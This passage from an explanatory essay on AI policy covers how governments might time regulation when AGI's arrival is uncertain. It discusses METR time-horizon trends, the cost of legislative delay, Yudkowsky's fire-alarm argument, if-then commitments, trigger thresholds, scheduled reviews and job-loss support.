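But without a stated condition, nobody outside the government could check whether the danger was real. Transformer notes that the administration already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, so the order could have been a safety measure or an attempt to hurt a company it disliked. A published threshold would not stop officials from acting in bad faith, but it would give courts and customers a standard to compare the facts with.

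The government then used similar pressure elsewhere. In late June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for "covered frontier models" but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. That description seems fair if developers expect that refusing would lead to an order like the one in June.

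Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the most advanced open models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. A better threshold would not solve this problem, because no government can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. The June order worked only because Anthropic ran the models itself and could turn them off.

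## Planning without an arrival date

The American order of June 2026 took effect almost immediately, but most laws take years, and AI keeps improving while legislators work. How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI is changing and which change the law must address.

### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose that a measure of AI's ability doubles every *d* months, and that a government takes *L* months to recognise a problem and respond to it. During the delay, the measure grows by a factor of

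growth = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If the measure doubles every six months, it will double four times during a two-year delay. The new law will then first apply to AI that scores sixteen times as high as the AI that prompted it.

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, while *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts the more recent doubling time at around 3.5 months.

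| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Growth in two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 3.5 months | 4.9 times | 116 times |

Eight months is about how long the EU took to pass the Digital Omnibus, which was quick for a law.

The doubling time can also change during the delay. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, apparently because of models trained to reason at length. A planner who relied on the older trend would have planned for too little growth.

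However, a model that can do tasks sixteen times as long is not sixteen times as useful or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute tasks to half-hour tasks was much easier than going from half-hour tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The time horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of six months, that would put a model about seven months too early or too late on the trend.

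Progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If horizons double every six months, a constant 33-fold gap would put real work about two and a half years behind the benchmarks, but Naam thinks the gap is growing.

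The arithmetic looks very different for a law about jobs, which depends on how much people use AI. In American factories, the ratio of electric to other power doubled only about every five years between 1899 and the early 1920s. If generative AI's share of American working hours grew at that pace, it would rise from just under 6% in August 2025 to about 8% after a two-year delay. Even if the ratio of AI to other hours doubled every year, the share would reach only about 20%.

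A two-year delay could therefore be disastrous for a rule about cyberattacks but tolerable for a retraining programme. People who accept all this still disagree about what governments should do, partly because they worry about different dates.

### Building resilience while AI spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They want governments to use that time to build resilience, which means preparing before a harm occurs so that it does less damage. For example, a hospital can prepare to work on paper when its computers fail without knowing whether AGI has arrived, and this would help it cope with an AI-assisted cyberattack or an ordinary power cut.

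In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that keeping AI from people who would misuse it will be enough. They also want institutions to change. For example, if AI discovers promising drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would ask how to speed up the trials safely.

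One objection is that an attacker does not have to wait for AI to spread. A single group with a capable model could attack a power grid years before most firms have reorganised around AI. Some essential services may also adopt AI before they are ready. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. If they are right, some of the services where failure would be worst will have the least time to adapt.

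Kapoor and colleagues can reply that their approach includes early warning. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and in the first results expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Most resilience measures would also help if AI advanced suddenly, as long as they were already in place.

Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. But a term this popular can cover almost any project. Measuring how quickly hospitals and power companies recover in drills, before and after the spending, would give more convincing evidence of resilience.

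### Acting before people agree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks waiting for agreement is a mistake because no event will produce it. His argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a famous experiment.

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

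If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). At least one student did so in three of the eight groups, or 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look foolish. Each student tries to seem calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

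Yudkowsky argues that many signs will precede AGI, but none will be a clear warning, because people can always dispute what a sign means. When a computer beats a champion at the board game Go, for example, people can conclude either that AI has advanced or that Go was easier than it seemed. Even experts close to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1901, two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

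Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. One was a high score on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Within months, researchers greatly improved the results on that test, though the new score was still below the level the panellist had ruled out.

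MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's conclusion that people can "either act despite that, or not act", and that those who wait will probably act too late.

The AGI announcements of September 2026 fit this prediction well, since informed people kept disagreeing. The historical examples are weaker evidence because they are two memorable misses, by Wright and Fermi, and Yudkowsky accepts that other people said "decades" when a technology really was decades away.

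The smoke experiment has another possible explanation. Students who had not reported the smoke often told the psychologists afterwards that they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam. Seeing others stay calm may have changed what they believed, as well as making them afraid of embarrassment. If so, clearer evidence could help more than Yudkowsky suggests.

Katja Grace, who has led several surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She argued that fire alarms are a poor model for how groups come to act. People often ignore real alarms, and fear of embarrassment may explain less of their inaction than Yudkowsky thinks. Groups can also start to act gradually without one decisive signal, as evidence builds up and respected people speak out.

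In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made the subject much easier to raise in public, but it did not settle when AGI would arrive or what governments should do.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for cheap measures. In 2017 he mainly wanted people to start research on making AI safe, and starting too early would have wasted only a few research grants. His argument is much weaker support for an expensive measure, such as halting AI development, because people may hesitate to do that for reasons other than embarrassment.

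### Deciding in advance what would justify action

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. A signal works better if everyone has already agreed what to do when they hear it. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, made a similar proposal for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government would promise to require certain protections if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing.

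In one of Karnofsky's examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers could not easily get this help. Two people who expect such a model at different times, one next year and the other in 2050, can sign the same commitment because neither has to accept the other's forecast.

Sarma and colleagues are cautious about automatic responses of this kind. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their importance when AI reaches them. They prefer to use thresholds as prompts to reassess policy. For example, if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, planners would have to reconsider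 any policy that assumed AGI was far away.

Karnofsky could fairly reply that nobody had promised to do anything when a model passed a law exam. But a recent case shows that people can dispute a threshold even when a company has promised to act on it.

Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model crosses it roughly when Anthropic's overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it.

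Cotra relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated a doubled pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate was therefore almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extended to both sides of it. Outsiders could not check the estimate properly because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers.

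A company could instead watch how much AI speeds up its researchers, which changes before overall progress does. On Cotra's rough assumptions, researchers have to work about four to nine times as fast for overall progress to double, because progress also depends on computing power. A trigger set at a threefold speed-up would therefore give some warning. But researchers are poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

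### Waiting for stronger evidence

People who want to wait stress the harm that acting on a mistake could do, and Sarma and colleagues set out their reasons. Early rules may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and may stop people from using AI for defence. They may also prevent useful research, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made. If any small chance of catastrophe justifies spending more on precaution, there is also no obvious point at which to stop spending.

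Forecasts also change too often to be a reliable guide. In late 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Less than a year later, his group forecast that AI would probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027. The forecasts concern slightly different milestones, but a law tied to such forecasts would have needed rewriting twice.

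The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in 2020 that there would be time to wait. He proposed watching for "canaries", advances such as self-driving cars that would come well before human-level AI. One reader replied in the online discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* that the time between the canaries and human-level AI may be short. People may also fail to treat a canary as a warning. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and Kapoor and colleagues describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, but few people took this as a sign that human-level AI was close.

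The International AI Safety Report (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared or even unable to reduce the risk. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but with AI the danger may grow within months, while people are still studying it.

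The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma while evidence is still limited: early warning systems that trigger protective measures when new evidence appears, and rules that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Such rules put the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which encourages it to find out more.

Whether to wait depends partly on how easily one can change course afterwards. When Greenspan declined to raise interest rates in 1996, the Fed could still have raised them at its next meeting. Governments can also wait for better data before deciding which workers to retrain. Danish records showed little effect of AI on jobs up to early 2024. But waiting is much riskier with a dangerous open model, because nobody can recall it once it has been released.

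### Choosing where to set a trigger

The best level for a trigger depends on how much harm false alarms and misses each do. Suppose regulators will test 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and can set the trigger at a score of 40, 60 or 80. Suppose also that a false alarm does one unit of harm. The last three columns show the total harm from mistakes under three different assumptions about how much harm missing a dangerous model does.

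| Trigger | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | A miss costs 2 | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 60 | 9 of 10 | 15 of 90 | 17 | 25 | 115 |
| 80 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 11 | 43 | 403 |

The best trigger is 80 if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, 60 if it is between 4 and 30 times as bad, and 40 if it is a hundred times as bad. Two people who agree about the test could therefore still want different triggers, because one is more worried about a catastrophe and the other about needless restrictions.

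The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response, so the threshold for requesting another week of tests can be much lower than the threshold for a criminal ban.

Regulators also have to allow for the time they need to respond. If a government needs *L* months to put protections in place, it should set

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that protections take a year to build. If the time horizon doubles every six months, the government should start building them when it reaches 40 hours. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the government should start at about 15 hours. Progress could then stall, and the government would have prepared for nothing. A government that takes longer to build protections has to start earlier, so it has to accept more false alarms.

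Current measurements may be too noisy for this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both triggers in the example fall inside that interval, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed either one. At a six-month doubling time, the interval covers almost two years of progress.

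A bad test can also make both kinds of mistake at once. *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases and still overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Changing its alert threshold would have reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, and reducing both would have required a better test.

### Separate indicators for separate responses

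Sarma and colleagues recommend tying each policy to whichever stage matters for it: capability, deployment or a changed society. Each stage can have its own indicators:

| Stage | Possible indicator | Response that could depend on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Success in tests of hacking or weapons design | Stronger safeguards or a restricted release |
| Deployment | Share of power companies that let AI control equipment | Safety standards, backup systems and accident reports |
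| Social effect | Job losses and falling wages | Income support and retraining |

An official does not need to decide whether all this counts as AGI. The indicators could also move separately, with hacking ability rising sharply while employment barely changes.

Governments already respond to recessions before their start dates are official. In the United States, a committee of economists decides when a recession began, often long afterwards. On 1 December 2008 it announced that one had begun in December 2007. Congress had already passed tax rebates in February 2008 because employment and spending looked weak.

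The economist Claudia Sahm later proposed triggering such payments when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. The rule matches past American recessions well, though Sahm knew their dates when she designed it. In the summer of 2024 the threshold was met, but no recession followed. Automatic payments would have gone out on a false alarm, but fairly little money would have been wasted, since most of it would have gone to people who could use it.

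### Reviews on a fixed date

A scheduled review makes legislators reconsider a law even if nobody has declared an emergency. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is probably the most successful example. It originally required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. It also required them to reassess these limits at least every four years from 1990, using the latest science. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

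The treaty was easy to revise because countries could tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered without each having to ratify a new agreement. Industry had also found substitutes, so the reviews were not the only reason the treaty succeeded.

Scheduling a review does not guarantee a serious one. Canada's Bank Act expires unless Parliament renews it, normally every five years, but Parliament has postponed the deadline more than once. Reviews of AI would also have to be frequent. If the time horizons of AI models doubled every 3.5 months, they would grow about elevenfold between annual reviews and about 1.8-fold between quarterly ones. Sarma and colleagues likewise think annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances very quickly. Officials could update the indicators every quarter and leave changes to the law for an annual review.

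### Powers that grow with measured harm

Regulators can also start with light rules and tighten them as harm appears. California did this with Cruise's driverless taxis. In August 2023, after one collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles got Cruise to halve its active fleet in San Francisco. In October, another Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about six metres, and the department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Officials could act without deciding whether self-driving cars had arrived, and other companies could keep operating.

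The case also shows how much this approach depends on honest reporting. The department accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, an accusation the company disputed. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash. An AI developer would have similar reasons to hide an accident, so regulators need access to records and the power to penalise lying.

This method suits harms that begin small and can be counted. It offers little protection against a first accident that kills thousands of people, so AI systems need to be tested for dangers of that kind before release.

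### Support tied to job losses

In the United States, the Extended Benefits programme triggers extra weeks of unemployment benefit when a state's unemployment is high and has risen enough above its level in earlier years. In late 2010, after the financial crisis, unemployment was still over 9% but had stopped rising, so many states were about to lose the extra weeks. Congress let them compare current unemployment with an earlier year instead. A trigger for AI could fail in the same way if it counted only new job losses and ignored people who had been out of work for years.

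Another American programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, paid for retraining and extra income support for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, and *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used this to compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Those who got help because their investigator was lenient earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. This is good evidence that retraining can work, at least for a time. Congress nevertheless let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

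Applicants for trade assistance had to show that imports had contributed to their job losses. Showing that AI had contributed would be much harder. A company might blame AI for cuts that it would have made anyway, or replace workers with AI and describe the cuts as ordinary savings. It would be simpler to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, and to increase the help when job losses rise. This would cost more, but workers would not have to wait for economists to agree on how many job losses AI had caused.

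Sarma and colleagues warn that governments have to build such a system before they need it, because legislation, funding and retraining places can take years to arrange. In March 2020, for example, Congress wanted to replace the wages that millions of people were losing in the pandemic, but many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a different top-up for each worker. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.
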